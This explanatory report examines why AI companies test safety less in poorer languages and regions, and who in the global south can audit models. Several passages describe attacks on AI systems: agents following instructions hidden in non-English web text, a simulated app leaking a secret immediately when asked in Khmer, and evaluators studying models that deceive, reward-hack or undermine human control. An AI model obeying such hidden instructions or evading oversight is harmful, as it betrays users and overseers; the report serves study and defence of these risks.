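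## Why do companies test some languages and regions less than others?

Companies have less reason to test in languages and regions where a failure would do them less harm. A wrong answer in Kiswahili probably brings a smaller legal bill and less bad publicity than the same answer in English, while a proper test costs about as much in either language. The main exception is testing whether a model will help with weapons or cyberattacks, because a weakness in any language can hurt people in a company's richest markets.

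### When a test pays for itself

Suppose that a company is deciding whether to test its model's health advice in one more language. If it cares only about profit, it will do so when

*N* × *p* × *d* × (*L* + *R*) > *F*.

*N* is the number of people who use the model in that language, *p* is the chance that it seriously harms any one of them in a year, and *d* is the share of those harms that testing would prevent. *L* is the legal cost the company expects from each harm, and *R* is the business it expects to lose. *F* is the yearly cost of testing and of fixing what the tests find, which is roughly the same however many users there are. (In the earlier formula for small markets, *F* was a fine.)

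In a hypothetical case, a language has 10 million users, the model seriously harms one in a million of them each year, and testing would prevent half of those harms, or five a year. If testing costs $500,000, it saves the company money only when each harm would cost the company more than $100,000.

Suppose testing a model would spare five people a year from harm, whether the market is rich or poor. If each harm would cost the company $1 million in the rich market, testing there saves it $5 million a year, so it tests. If each harm would cost it $20,000 in the poor market, testing saves only $100,000 a year, which is less than the testing costs, so the company doesn't test.

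The number of users matters just as much. At $1 million per harm, a language needs only 1 million users to justify the test, but at $20,000 it needs 50 million. A company could therefore sensibly test in Danish and skip a language with 40 million users in poor countries.

A greater need for testing may not change the company's decision. Suppose bad advice is three times as dangerous in the poor market, because malaria is common and doctors are scarce. Testing would prevent harm to 15 people a year, but it would save the company only $300,000. The company also has to guess *p* before testing, and a manager who never sees a complaint in Kiswahili may guess too low.

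Some companies have aims besides profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of a planned share sale, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people could include a parent in Mombasa. But Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance.

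### What a harmed user costs the company

A company loses almost no money when a harmed user leaves. Appfigures' *ChatGPT at 3* estimates that people spent $301 million on ChatGPT through the two main app stores in April 2026. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that is about $3 per user per year. The true average is higher, since the estimate leaves out subscriptions bought on the website, business contracts and advertising. But even at $30 per user a year, a single harm would have to drive away more than 600 people for a year to cost the company $20,000, so *R* depends mostly on publicity.

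Users in poorer countries also bring in less money. Between the ChatGPT app's launch in May 2023 and 2025, the United States accounted for 10.3% of installs but over 38% of revenue, according to DT Next's *ChatGPT beats all competitors in revenue generation from users*. The app therefore earned about five times as much per American install as per install elsewhere. India accounted for more installs, at 13.7%. Apps of all kinds earn about $0.03 per download in India, compared with more than $0.20 in Southeast Asia and Latin America, according to TechRepublic's *India's App Boom Has a Revenue Problem*.

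Advertising doesn't remove the gap in revenue per user. Pinterest, which earns its money from adverts, made $7.64 per user in the United States and Canada in the third quarter of 2025, $1.31 in Europe and $0.21 everywhere else, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would show adverts to ChatGPT users in India on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan (IANS, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*, 2026). OpenAI should then earn more from each Indian user, but probably still much less than from each American one.

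Consumer revenue matters less to a company that sells mainly to businesses. According to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), subscriptions brought in less than 20% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and about a third of its revenue came from outside the United States. A bank in Nairobi buying a chatbot can ask for test results in Kiswahili before it signs, which a parent with a free account cannot do.

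The legal cost probably differs even more between countries. In August 2025 the parents of a Californian teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI announced parental controls a week later and then offered them worldwide. The timing suggests that the lawsuit and its press coverage made the company act sooner, though it may already have planned the controls.

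A parent in Mombasa would find it much harder to win such a case. If she has a one in fifty chance of winning $500,000, her claim costs the company $10,000 on average. If an American family has a one in five chance of winning $5 million, their claim costs it $1 million on average. These figures are also invented, but they show how *L* could differ a hundredfold for the same mistake.

Testing can increase a company's legal risk. If OpenAI tests its models' advice on fevers in Kiswahili, finds that the advice often omits malaria and does not fix it, a lawyer can later use the results to show that the company knew about the problem. If the company never tests, a lawyer has no such results to use. A court could remove this incentive not to test by treating a failure to test as negligence in itself.

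### Where the testing money goes

The $500,000 is probably too high for the part of the work done in Kenya. Suppose clinicians in Mombasa spend half an hour on each of 700 questions, and three of them then spend two minutes each on every answer from six model releases a year. That comes to 770 hours, which would cost $38,500 at $50 an hour.

Fixing the failures could cost far more than testing for them. One engineer at a leading AI company can cost more than $500,000 a year, and a manager who assigns that engineer to improve Kiswahili health advice has to take them off other work, such as features for customers who pay more. If most of the cost is engineers' time, the main constraint is the shortage of engineers in San Francisco.

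Testing also has recurring costs. The Frontier Model Forum warns that test questions can leak into training data, so developers have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. It also wants developers to compare automated grading with human grading separately in each language. Experts for weapons tests are scarce.

Public test sets show which languages get tested first. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 languages, according to the Forum. One of them, AILuminate, covers English, French and Chinese, and its makers plan to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, but no language native to Africa.

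### What Facebook spent, and where

Social media is the best documented parallel because internal documents have reached the press. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (now Meta), released thousands of pages from the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that, according to an internal summary from 2020, 84% of Facebook's efforts against misinformation went to the United States and 16% to the rest of the world. Ranking Digital Rights (2021), a group that assesses technology companies, put the American share of the budget at 87%, although Americans were about 10% of daily users.

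On those figures, Facebook spent roughly 50 to 60 times as much per American user as per user elsewhere. The difference in protection was probably smaller, because some of the tools Facebook built with the American money must have worked in other countries too, and 2020 was an American election year. A spokesman said at the time that the figures left out Facebook's outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked outside the United States.

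Revenue can't fully explain the imbalance. American customers supplied about 37% of Meta's revenue in 2025, according to its accounts, which assign revenue by advertisers' addresses rather than where users live. The American share of the misinformation budget was more than twice as large. A likely reason is that Facebook's American failures led to hearings in Congress and months of bad press, which would raise *L* and *R* in the model.

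Facebook also ranked countries for election protection. Platformer's *The tier list* reported that Brazil, India and the United States were in the top tier, which had "war rooms" and continuous monitoring. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy came next, followed by 22 more countries, and most of the world was in the lowest tier. Brazil and India were not rich, so a very large number of users or a politically important election could make up for low revenue per user.

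Ethiopia had neither advantage. Facebook listed it as a country at risk but did not deploy tools there to automatically detect worrying posts in local languages, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021). Reuters reported that in 2020 the company had no automatic detection of hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of the country's main languages. The war in Tigray that led to Meareg's lawsuit against Meta in Nairobi broke out that November.

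Companies may undertest even a language with many speakers. According to KQED, Facebook's documents showed that the company routinely struggled with Arabic and had nobody who could speak most of the language's dialects. An AI company could make the same mistake by testing only in formal written Arabic and recording the whole language as covered.

Myanmar shows how publicity can change a company's spending. Reuters found that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. In 2018, United Nations investigators said social media had played a determining role in spreading hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Facebook increased the number of Burmese-speaking reviewers to about 100 by the end of that year, after the army had already driven more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country.

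Facebook responded to the leaked papers by saying that it had invested $13 billion in safety and had more than 40,000 people working on it, according to The Daily Beast's *These Are the Most Damning Bits From 'The Facebook Papers'*. Those totals don't show how the company divided the money, which was the subject of the complaint. Facebook also told Reuters that it had since added detection of hate speech in Amharic and Oromo.

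Some of a model's English safety training carries over to other languages, whereas a moderator who reads only English cannot review a post in Amharic. Equally uneven spending across languages should therefore leave a smaller gap in protection with AI models than with content moderation.

### Fines, liability and shared tests

Newer documents show that Meta compared the cost of safety with the cost of being punished. Carrier Management (2025) published a Reuters investigation into how Meta handled demands to verify the identity of all its advertisers, which would reduce scams. Meta estimated that verification would cost about $2 billion, roughly 1.2% of its 2024 revenue, and that it could lose up to another 4.8% of revenue from having to block some advertisers. It chose a "reactive only" stance, verifying all advertisers only where the law required it.

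Meta expected to pay less in fines than it earned from scam adverts. Its documents show that it anticipated fines of up to $1 billion, according to PPC Land, while the scam adverts with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz found that the company had projected a total of about $16 billion a year from scams and banned goods.

According to Carrier Management, regulators in Taiwan, which has only 23 million people, threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. It paid only about $590,000 in fines in 2025, so the threat influenced Meta more than the fines it paid. Kenya could pass the same law, but a company that earns little there might prefer to leave.

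The table applies four changes to the poor market in the invented example. Each row changes only one thing.

| Change | Yearly gain from testing | Yearly cost of testing | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $500,000 | No |
| A $5 million fine for not testing, with a 10% chance of getting caught | $600,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| A liability rule that adds $100,000 to the expected legal cost of each harm | $600,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
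| Ten companies split $450,000 of the cost by sharing a test set | $100,000 | $95,000 | Yes, barely |
| Automation cuts the cost by 60% | $100,000 | $200,000 | No |

The threat of a fine gives a company a reason to satisfy the regulator, which does not always reduce harm. When Japanese officials began checking for scams by searching Meta's public library of adverts, Meta staff identified the most common searches, ran them repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. According to internal documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the adverts were removed from its platforms as well as the library, and that user reports of scams had halved in a year. An AI company could similarly train its model on the few Kiswahili questions a regulator is known to ask.

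Liability gives a company more reason to prevent the harm itself. Meta's staff, for example, calculated that European and British rules making the company liable for users' losses to scams could cost it up to $9.3 billion. But liability works only if victims find out what happened and can sue.

Sharing a test set helps most when writing the questions is the main expense. If $400,000 of the $500,000 instead pays for engineers to fix the model, ten companies that split the remaining $100,000 still pay $410,000 each, and none of them tests. Publishing every company's score could further encourage testing by raising *R*, since a newspaper in Nairobi could then report which chatbot gave the worst advice.

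Protecting one market can also move harm to another. When Taiwan's rules stopped an advertiser there, Meta's system showed the same adverts more often in other countries, and an internal document noted that the harm would move with the adverts. This doesn't happen with medical advice, because a better answer in French doesn't make the Kiswahili answer worse. But scammers who use AI might well switch languages if their requests stopped working in English and still worked in Tagalog.

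### Why weapons tests cover more languages

The number of ordinary users who speak a language hardly affects how much a company gains from testing its safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks in that language. Suppose that testing and fixing the safeguards in Giriama lowered the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack by 0.1 percentage points, and that such an attack would cost the company $1 billion in lawsuits, lost contracts and new restrictions. The work would be worth $1 million a year, twice its cost, even if the company had no customers who spoke Giriama.

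The gain would be much smaller if Hausa were just as weak, because the attacker could switch to it. A company therefore benefits most from measures that work in many languages. One option is a filter that translates every request into English before checking it. The company can then test the filter in a varied sample of languages, including some it has never trained on.

A model's weakness in one language can also harm customers in rich markets who don't speak it. The Frontier Model Forum describes attacks in which someone hides instructions in non-English text on a web page or in a document, and an AI agent reads and follows them. An agent working for a law firm in Boston could come across such instructions in Kiswahili. The Forum adds that some technical knowledge is available mainly in languages other than English, so testing only in English may underestimate what a model can help an attacker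 do.

Self-interest still leads to too little testing. A pandemic could do trillions of dollars of damage, far more than any AI company could pay, so a company that counted only its own losses would spend less on preventing one than the public would want. But the attacker's language has little effect on this shortfall.

Some of the work on weapons could make tests of local harm cheaper. A company that has found reliable Kiswahili translators and built tools for grading Kiswahili answers can use them for health questions too. It would still need clinicians to write the questions. A filter that translates requests into English also won't detect that a polite, fluent answer has left out malaria.

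### Will AI make testing cheap enough?

Running a test is already cheap. Suppose it costs two cents to translate a prompt, generate an answer and have another model grade it. A 700-prompt test would then cost $14 per language, or $98,000 for all 7,000 languages if machine translation could handle them. On this view, cost will soon not justify skipping any language that a model can write.

This is a good argument for running basic tests widely, but a cheap test may prevent fewer harms. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translated English questions can miss harms that have no English equivalent. Suppose an automated test in the poor market costs $10,000 and prevents 10% of harms, or one a year. It saves the company $20,000, so the company runs it. The company can then report that it has tested the language, even though the full test would have protected four more people a year.

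AI could help more by making failures cheaper to fix. AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies, and if it also takes over most of the work of finding and correcting bad answers, *F* could fall a lot. In the example, *F* has to fall by more than 80%, with the test working as well as before, for the company to test in the poor market.

### Will growth correct the neglect?

India gives the strongest reason to expect companies to catch up on their own. OpenAI's India head said that by November 2026 the country had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other, and that its total had doubled since January (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). He also said the company's real focus there was Hindi and regional languages (杨, *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*, 2026). OpenAI is building Hindi voices for its products (Business Standard,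 *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji*, 2026).

These investments make ChatGPT easier to use, but they don't guarantee that anyone tests its safety in Hindi. Still, the model predicts that companies will eventually test in languages with many users. With 100 million users in one language, testing saves $1 million a year even if each harm costs only $20,000. Adverts and local payments should help too, because they give the company more to lose in India and give Indian courts assets to seize.

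Revenue per user may take much longer to catch up. *Pinterest reports solid user growth in Q3* (Hutchinson, 2026) shows that 17 million of Pinterest's 21 million new users that quarter were outside the United States and Europe, although it still earned much more from users in those two markets. A year earlier, its revenue per user outside North America and Europe was growing by 44% a year, against 5% in the United States and Canada. If both rates continued, revenue per user would be equal in the two regions after about 11 years.

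People get hurt while the company waits for the market to grow. In the poor market, testing pays only once a language has 50 million users. If the number of users grows steadily from zero to 50 million over five years, the model will seriously harm about 125 people in that time, and testing from the start would have spared about 60 of them. Giriama has far fewer than 50 million speakers, so on these numbers growth alone would never make testing it pay.

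## Who is able to test models in the global south?

People in the global south can already test chatbots for local harms, and in India and Southeast Asia they do so on a fairly large scale. A few Kenyan clinicians need little more than an account and a spreadsheet to check what ChatGPT tells a parent in Mombasa about a fever. Testing whether a model will help with weapons or serious cyberattacks is much more demanding, and companies give the deepest access to a handful of organisations based mainly in the United States and Britain. For both kinds of harm, it is hardest to find someone who has to act on the results.

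### What an audit needs

An audit is a safety evaluation by an *external evaluator*, a tester independent of the company that made the model. It requires access to the model, native speakers who know the subject, local test material, computing power, secure handling of sensitive material, and someone with a duty to respond.

How much access a tester needs depends on the question. An ordinary account is enough to find out what ChatGPT tells parents about fevers, but not whether a bad answer comes from the weights or from a filter. It also doesn't let anyone test a model before its release, when the results could most easily change it. Companies can give testers much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and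 monitored AI. They also decided which of that private information METR could publish.

Kenya has many Kiswahili speakers, but far fewer who also know paediatrics and can spare a week to grade chatbot answers. Speakers abroad can fill only part of the gap. In the safety institutes' 2025 joint exercise, Canada's institute supplied reviewers for Cantonese and Telugu. Vij and colleagues report that translators wrote the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong, but the reviewers judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Similarly, a Kenyan nurse in Toronto could tell whether an answer was in good Kiswahili, but might not know where a parent in Mombasa can get a malaria test.

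Good local test material is scarce even in India, which has a large AI industry. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026), a paper about software that listens to medical consultations and writes the notes, recommends testing it mainly on real consultations, which are hard to get because of concerns about consent, ownership and patients' privacy. Test questions can also miss local crime. In Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026), a researcher at AI4Bharat, a lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wonders whether Western-built models would recognise scams that use India's payment system or national identity numbers.

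Africa has at least one large set of medical questions, AfriMed-QA, with about 15,000 questions in English collected from more than 60 medical schools in 16 countries. But a model that picks "malaria" from a list of four diseases may still fail to mention it when a parent describes a fever in everyday Kiswahili.

Computing is less of a problem for simple tests of a company's chatbot, since the chatbot runs on the company's own computers. Testers need to own or rent hardware to run large open-weight models. Tests of AI agents use far more computing because each attempt can involve many steps. According to Singapore AISI, Britain's institute carried out more than 130,000 runs for the cybersecurity half of the joint exercise.

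Secure handling matters most for tests of whether a model helps people make weapons. A university in Nairobi would need locked-down computers and vetted staff before a company would let it see the questions and answers. It would need neither to test a model's advice about fever, but it would have to protect patients' privacy if the questions came from real conversations.

If the university found that ChatGPT omitted malaria from half of its Kiswahili answers, it could publish the result and email OpenAI, but OpenAI would have no duty to reply. An evaluator in London might have the same problem, but OpenAI already answers to authorities in Europe and California for some risks, and an evaluator there can take its findings to them.

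### How much work is a hundred languages?

The joint exercise gives a way to estimate the work. Translating all 699 prompts into nine languages would produce 6,291 translations, and running the set in ten languages on two models would produce

699 × 10 × 2 = 13,980 answers.

One person would need 466 hours to review about 14,000 answers, assuming two minutes each. The actual number was closer to 12,000 because the Cantonese and Farsi sets were incomplete.

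For 100 languages, the same test would require about 69,000 translations and 140,000 answers. Reviewing the answers would take 4,660 hours with one reviewer per answer, which is too few for reliable results. With three reviewers per answer, and five minutes to correct each machine translation, the total is about 19,700 hours, or 11 people working full time for a year. Translation could easily take longer. Vij and colleagues report that machine translations into Cantonese needed heavy editing because the software kept drifting into Mandarin.

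OpenAI or Google could easily afford 11 salaries, but 11 people could not cover 100 languages. The project would need about 300 reviewers for just over a week each, plus people to recruit, train and check them. The main difficulty is organising all these people, which some organisations in the global south are already good at.

Karya, an Indian data company, reports that its workers completed 90,000 evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages in three weeks. At that pace, reviewing 140,000 answers three times each would take 14 weeks. Karya would struggle to find speakers of Wolof or Quechua in India, so it could not do this alone, but its record suggests the volume of work is manageable.

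A first audit can also be much smaller. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice that France's institute published in July 2026 for evaluators with limited resources. The advice is to first work out which decision a test will inform, then start with a light test to see whether a fuller one is worthwhile.

Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants to know whether to recommend a chatbot to parents. Two clinicians could write 50 questions about fevers and grade the answers in an afternoon. If 25 answers failed to mention malaria, the chatbot's true failure rate would probably be between 36% and 64%. That range is wide, but any rate in it is a good reason not to recommend the chatbot. The ministry would need a larger test only if the small one went well.

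### The network of safety institutes

The governments best placed to run larger tests belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) listed ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and no members are from Latin America or South Asia.

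Membership affects which languages get tested. Vij and colleagues explain that the joint exercise used languages in which the participating institutes had native speakers and expertise. Kiswahili was a natural choice once Kenya took part. Hausa, Bengali and Portuguese, each with at least tens of millions of speakers, were not tested.

The members also differ in size. The exercise lists 46 contributors without giving their countries, but the order of names suggests about 12 came from Singapore and four from Kenya. Australia could draw on researchers from five outside organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

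Budgets vary even more. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute in 2023, and the institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 budget. Singapore's institute grew out of a research centre the government set up in 2022 with S$50 million, about $36 million at the time. India's national AI programme, approved in 2024, set aside roughly 200 million rupees, or $2.5 million, for safe and trusted AI, about 0.2% of the programme's budget. These figures cover different periods and kinds of work, so they are only a rough guide to scale.

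*New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* (Daws, 2026) reports that New York State has opened a research centre at a public university to test advanced AI models independently. Kenya would probably find such a centre harder to afford, because its economy is less than a tenth the size of New York's, although it has more than twice as many people.

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, with its work spread across universities and other partners. The institute is not on the network's list of members, which may explain why a reviewer in Canada had to grade the answers in Telugu, a language with about 80 million speakers in India. The country has people who could do this work, at AI4Bharat and elsewhere.

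In Africa and Latin America, much of the relevant expertise is in universities and volunteer groups. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, has built datasets and tests for many African languages, mostly to measure how well models work. Chile's national AI centre has led the development of Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America. People who can build such a model or a translation test could fairly quickly learn to run a safety evaluation, but they would need funding and a reason to choose safety over other research.

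The network can help by sharing methods. Its first guidance document, completed in July 2026, advises external evaluators on choosing tests, drawing out a model's abilities and keeping records. But the network's members work for their own governments. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, said the institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Kenya's institute can do the same for Kenya, but Senegal and Bolivia are not members.

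### How rules and companies choose evaluators

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must usually have external evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks. Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The Code also suggests qualifications for members of evaluation teams, such as a PhD, a published evaluation method or three years of relevant work.

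These conditions are sensible for anyone who tests whether a model can help with nerve agents, but they favour people who already do this work. A chemist at the University of Nairobi may know a lot about toxic substances and speak fluent Kiswahili, but she can't get experience testing advanced models until a company gives her access to one. The conditions also don't mention language, so a developer can meet them with a team that speaks only English.

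A developer can also go ahead without external evaluators if it searches early and cannot find qualified ones. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Suppose a company advertised for someone to test its cyberattack safeguards in Kiswahili, and nobody with the right experience applied within four weeks. It could release the model without that external test, and the shortage of qualified Kiswahili speakers would be just as severe when it advertised for testers of its next model.

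The Code's rules on monitoring after release are more useful to a new evaluator. Unless a model is similarly safe to an earlier one, developers must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and generally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The rules don't limit applications to Europeans, so a Kenyan lab could apply to test for weapons or cyberattack risks in Kiswahili, though it would have no such right to test advice about fevers.

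Companies have given the deepest access to organisations they already know. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November 2026 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to study its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether this happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether tests or the models' reasoning can reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking* (scoring well without doing the task properly).

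None of these subjects is about a particular language or region, so the stated aims give the evaluators little reason to start with Kiswahili. They could still run some tests in it, and might find that a model is better at hiding its intentions in that language. The outside tests OpenAI has described for GPT-5 are not about a particular language or region either. Its examples were long tasks without supervision, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

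Even these well-connected evaluators got less than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the agreements fall short of the promise. A small lab in Nairobi would have less bargaining power than METR and should not expect better terms.

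### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

*Red teaming* means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the American nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised a red teaming challenge for people from nine Asian countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how it worked.

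Each country had a partner institute, such as the University of Tokyo or Indonesia's national research agency. The partners helped recruit 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. In online workshops, these experts chose the three kinds of bias that most concerned them in their country. India's group added caste, and South Korea's added physical appearance. A team in California might have thought of caste, but would have been less likely to know which stereotypes to look for.

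The experts then met in Singapore and tried to get biased answers from four models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, without knowing which was which. They worked first in English and then in their own languages, and had to write as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the model. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December, bringing the total to 362.

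| | In Singapore | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Answers they flagged as biased | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Answers that trained reviewers accepted as biased | 1,335 (60%) | 1,887 (61%) |

In Singapore, 86% of the successful attempts to get a biased answer took only one prompt. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well. About 69% of the successes were in languages other than English. This suggests that safeguards against bias were weaker in those languages, but it is not a failure rate, because IMDA does not compare the successes with the number of attempts in each language. IMDA also acknowledges that some participants were better at writing prompts in their own language.

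The reviewers rejected about 40% of the flagged answers. Some may have been duplicates or careless entries, but the rejections also suggest that people who know a culture well can disagree about what counts as a harmful stereotype. A company that hires one consultant per country would miss this disagreement.

IMDA repeated the challenge in 2026 with more than 80 people from 14 countries, including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. This time they tried to extract secret data from simulated apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) compares attacks on the same app in English and Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. A participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract the secret in English, while the app revealed it immediately in Khmer when asked whether it knew any special words. This is a single striking case, but Singapore AISI's summary of the full results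 also describes protection across languages as inadequate.

The challenges show that one well-funded host can organise testers from many countries, including some that do little AI research. They are less useful for tracking whether a model improves, because each measured something different. IMDA found the human work so demanding that it is looking for ways to automate it, partly by turning participants' prompts into reusable tests.

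### Samiksha and the limits of ordinary users

Samiksha, the Indian project that builds tests from local people's questions, is easier to repeat. Microsoft Research India, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project ran its health study in mid-2025 (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*).

In initial interviews, five Indian health organisations, most of which had already run their own chatbots, described what people ask and what makes an answer useful. They said, for example, that a chatbot should start by asking for missing details, because people often leave out important facts. The parent in Mombasa asking about a child's fever needs a chatbot that does this.

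Karya then recruited 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write health questions based on their own lives. They wrote 810 questions, such as whether papaya leaves help with dengue fever and whether women who often wear jeans are less likely to have children. Twenty-three speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, graded three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

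Bhatia and colleagues credit community health workers with a role in developing Samiksha, but in this study the role was indirect. Health organisations passed on the workers' preferences, such as for shorter answers than patients liked. The 15 writers were 19 to 36 years old, all used chatbots regularly, and 14 had studied at university. They knew much more about life in India than a tester in San Francisco would, but they were not typical of the rural families the health organisations serve.

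The graders were good at noticing unclear or incomplete answers but found accuracy hard to judge. This is a serious limitation for medical advice, since a fluent answer with the wrong dose could score well. Hamna and colleagues decided against writing reference answers because doctors' time is expensive and many questions had no single right answer. They recommend a separate scoring guide for experts to judge accuracy and safety.

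Machine judges did not solve the problem. GPT-4o gave nearly every answer a high score, and its scores correlated only weakly with the human ones (about 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). But the machine judges, like the human ones, scored Llama 3.1 lowest of the three models, so they may be good enough to rank models roughly before people check the most important answers.

The questions themselves had gaps. The writers tended to ask about less urgent problems, and the examples they saw influenced them, with several writing about rat bites after an example about snakebites. Hamna and colleagues also adapted 260 real chatbot questions into each language, but left them out of the evaluation because many made little sense without the rest of the conversation. A Kenyan version would need to include emergencies such as a feverish child who will not drink.

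Samiksha has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six subjects, with over 100,000 human evaluations, according to CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*. Experts now check a sample of the grades, which partly addresses the problem with accuracy. Groups in Brazil, Uganda and Sri Lanka have shown interest in copying the method, and Sri Lanka has already run a small version. Uganda would be a good test of whether the method works where no organisation like Karya exists to recruit and train the workers.

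### One auditor per country, or one per region?

Most low-income countries could not afford to build what Britain has. To take invented figures, suppose an auditing lab costs $1.5 million a year for engineers, computing and a secure office, plus $100,000 to write and grade tests in each language. If ten countries each set up a lab for one language, they would spend $16 million a year in total. A single regional lab covering all ten languages would cost $2.5 million.

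Nearly all of the saving comes from sharing engineers and equipment. Pooling does not make it cheaper to find a doctor who speaks Kiswahili, and a regional lab that cut spending on local experts would lose much of its value. In the joint exercise, which used a version of this arrangement, Singapore's institute ran the tests for all ten languages on its own open-source software, and each participating institute reviewed answers in the languages its staff knew. Kenya could therefore contribute without running the models itself.

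A regional lab would also get access to models more easily. OpenAI might agree to give one trusted organisation a version of a model without its safeguards, but it would probably refuse to do so for ten separate labs, since each copy or account adds to the risk of a leak. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* suggests a consortium whose members contribute medical data under shared rules and release only selected parts for testing. A regional lab could hold such data and test new models on questions that companies had never seen, which could also benefit hospitals.

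A big advantage of national auditors is that a government can require someone to act on their results. Kenya's health ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot that fails, but a lab that serves ten countries cannot make any of them refuse it. Those countries could agree in advance that their public clinics would not use a chatbot that missed malaria in more than a certain share of answers. Without such an agreement, they would be paying for reports that companies could ignore.

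A regional lab could also neglect small languages and politically sensitive subjects. Kiswahili would get attention in East Africa because several member countries use it, but almost nobody outside Kenya would argue for testing in Giriama. Governments might disagree about whether to test how chatbots discuss elections or homosexuality, and leave those tests out to avoid a dispute. If the lab made a mistake, the region might have no other lab to catch it.

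Bhatia and colleagues propose networks of researchers and civil society groups organised by region or by shared language features. Speakers of Yoruba and Vietnamese, for instance, could compare how models handle tones, which change the meaning of words in both languages. This would help them improve their testing methods, but a Vietnamese doctor could not say what a good answer to a Nigerian parent should include.

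The best arrangement is probably a regional lab for the technical work, with clinicians and question-writers in each country and a national ministry that has promised to use the results. A Kenyan group can already test models' advice about fevers and should not wait for such a lab. A shared lab would help most with testing cyberattack safeguards, because few countries in the region could meet the security requirements alone.

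### Labour without power

More testing in the global south could still leave people there with little influence over the models. A company could pay workers in Nairobi to grade thousands of answers, use the grades to improve its model and never tell the workers what it changed. That would probably make the model safer, but Kenyans would have no more say over which risks the company tests for.

This labour can be cheap. Hamna and colleagues report that workers on the Indian project earned 10 rupees (about 11 US cents) for each question they wrote and 20 rupees (about 22 cents) for each evaluation. At those rates, the work for the 100-language test, with three reviewers per answer, would cost about $100,000, excluding training, management and experts. The five health organisations were not paid for their time, although the researchers plan to pay such partners as the project grows.

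In each of the three exercises, people from poorer countries contributed local knowledge, while the organisers made most of the decisions about design.

| Exercise | Local contribution | Who led the design |
|---|---|---|
| Joint exercise, 2025 | Kenya reviewed answers in Kiswahili | Singapore's institute, with other members |
| Singapore challenge, 2024 | Experts chose the biases to test and wrote the prompts | IMDA and Humane Intelligence |
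| Samiksha health study, 2025 | Health organisations suggested topics and criteria, and native speakers wrote and graded | Microsoft Research India, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project |

Of the three exercises, the Singapore challenge gave local people the most say over what to look for. But all three were voluntary research, and none gave participants a way to make a company fix the problems they found.

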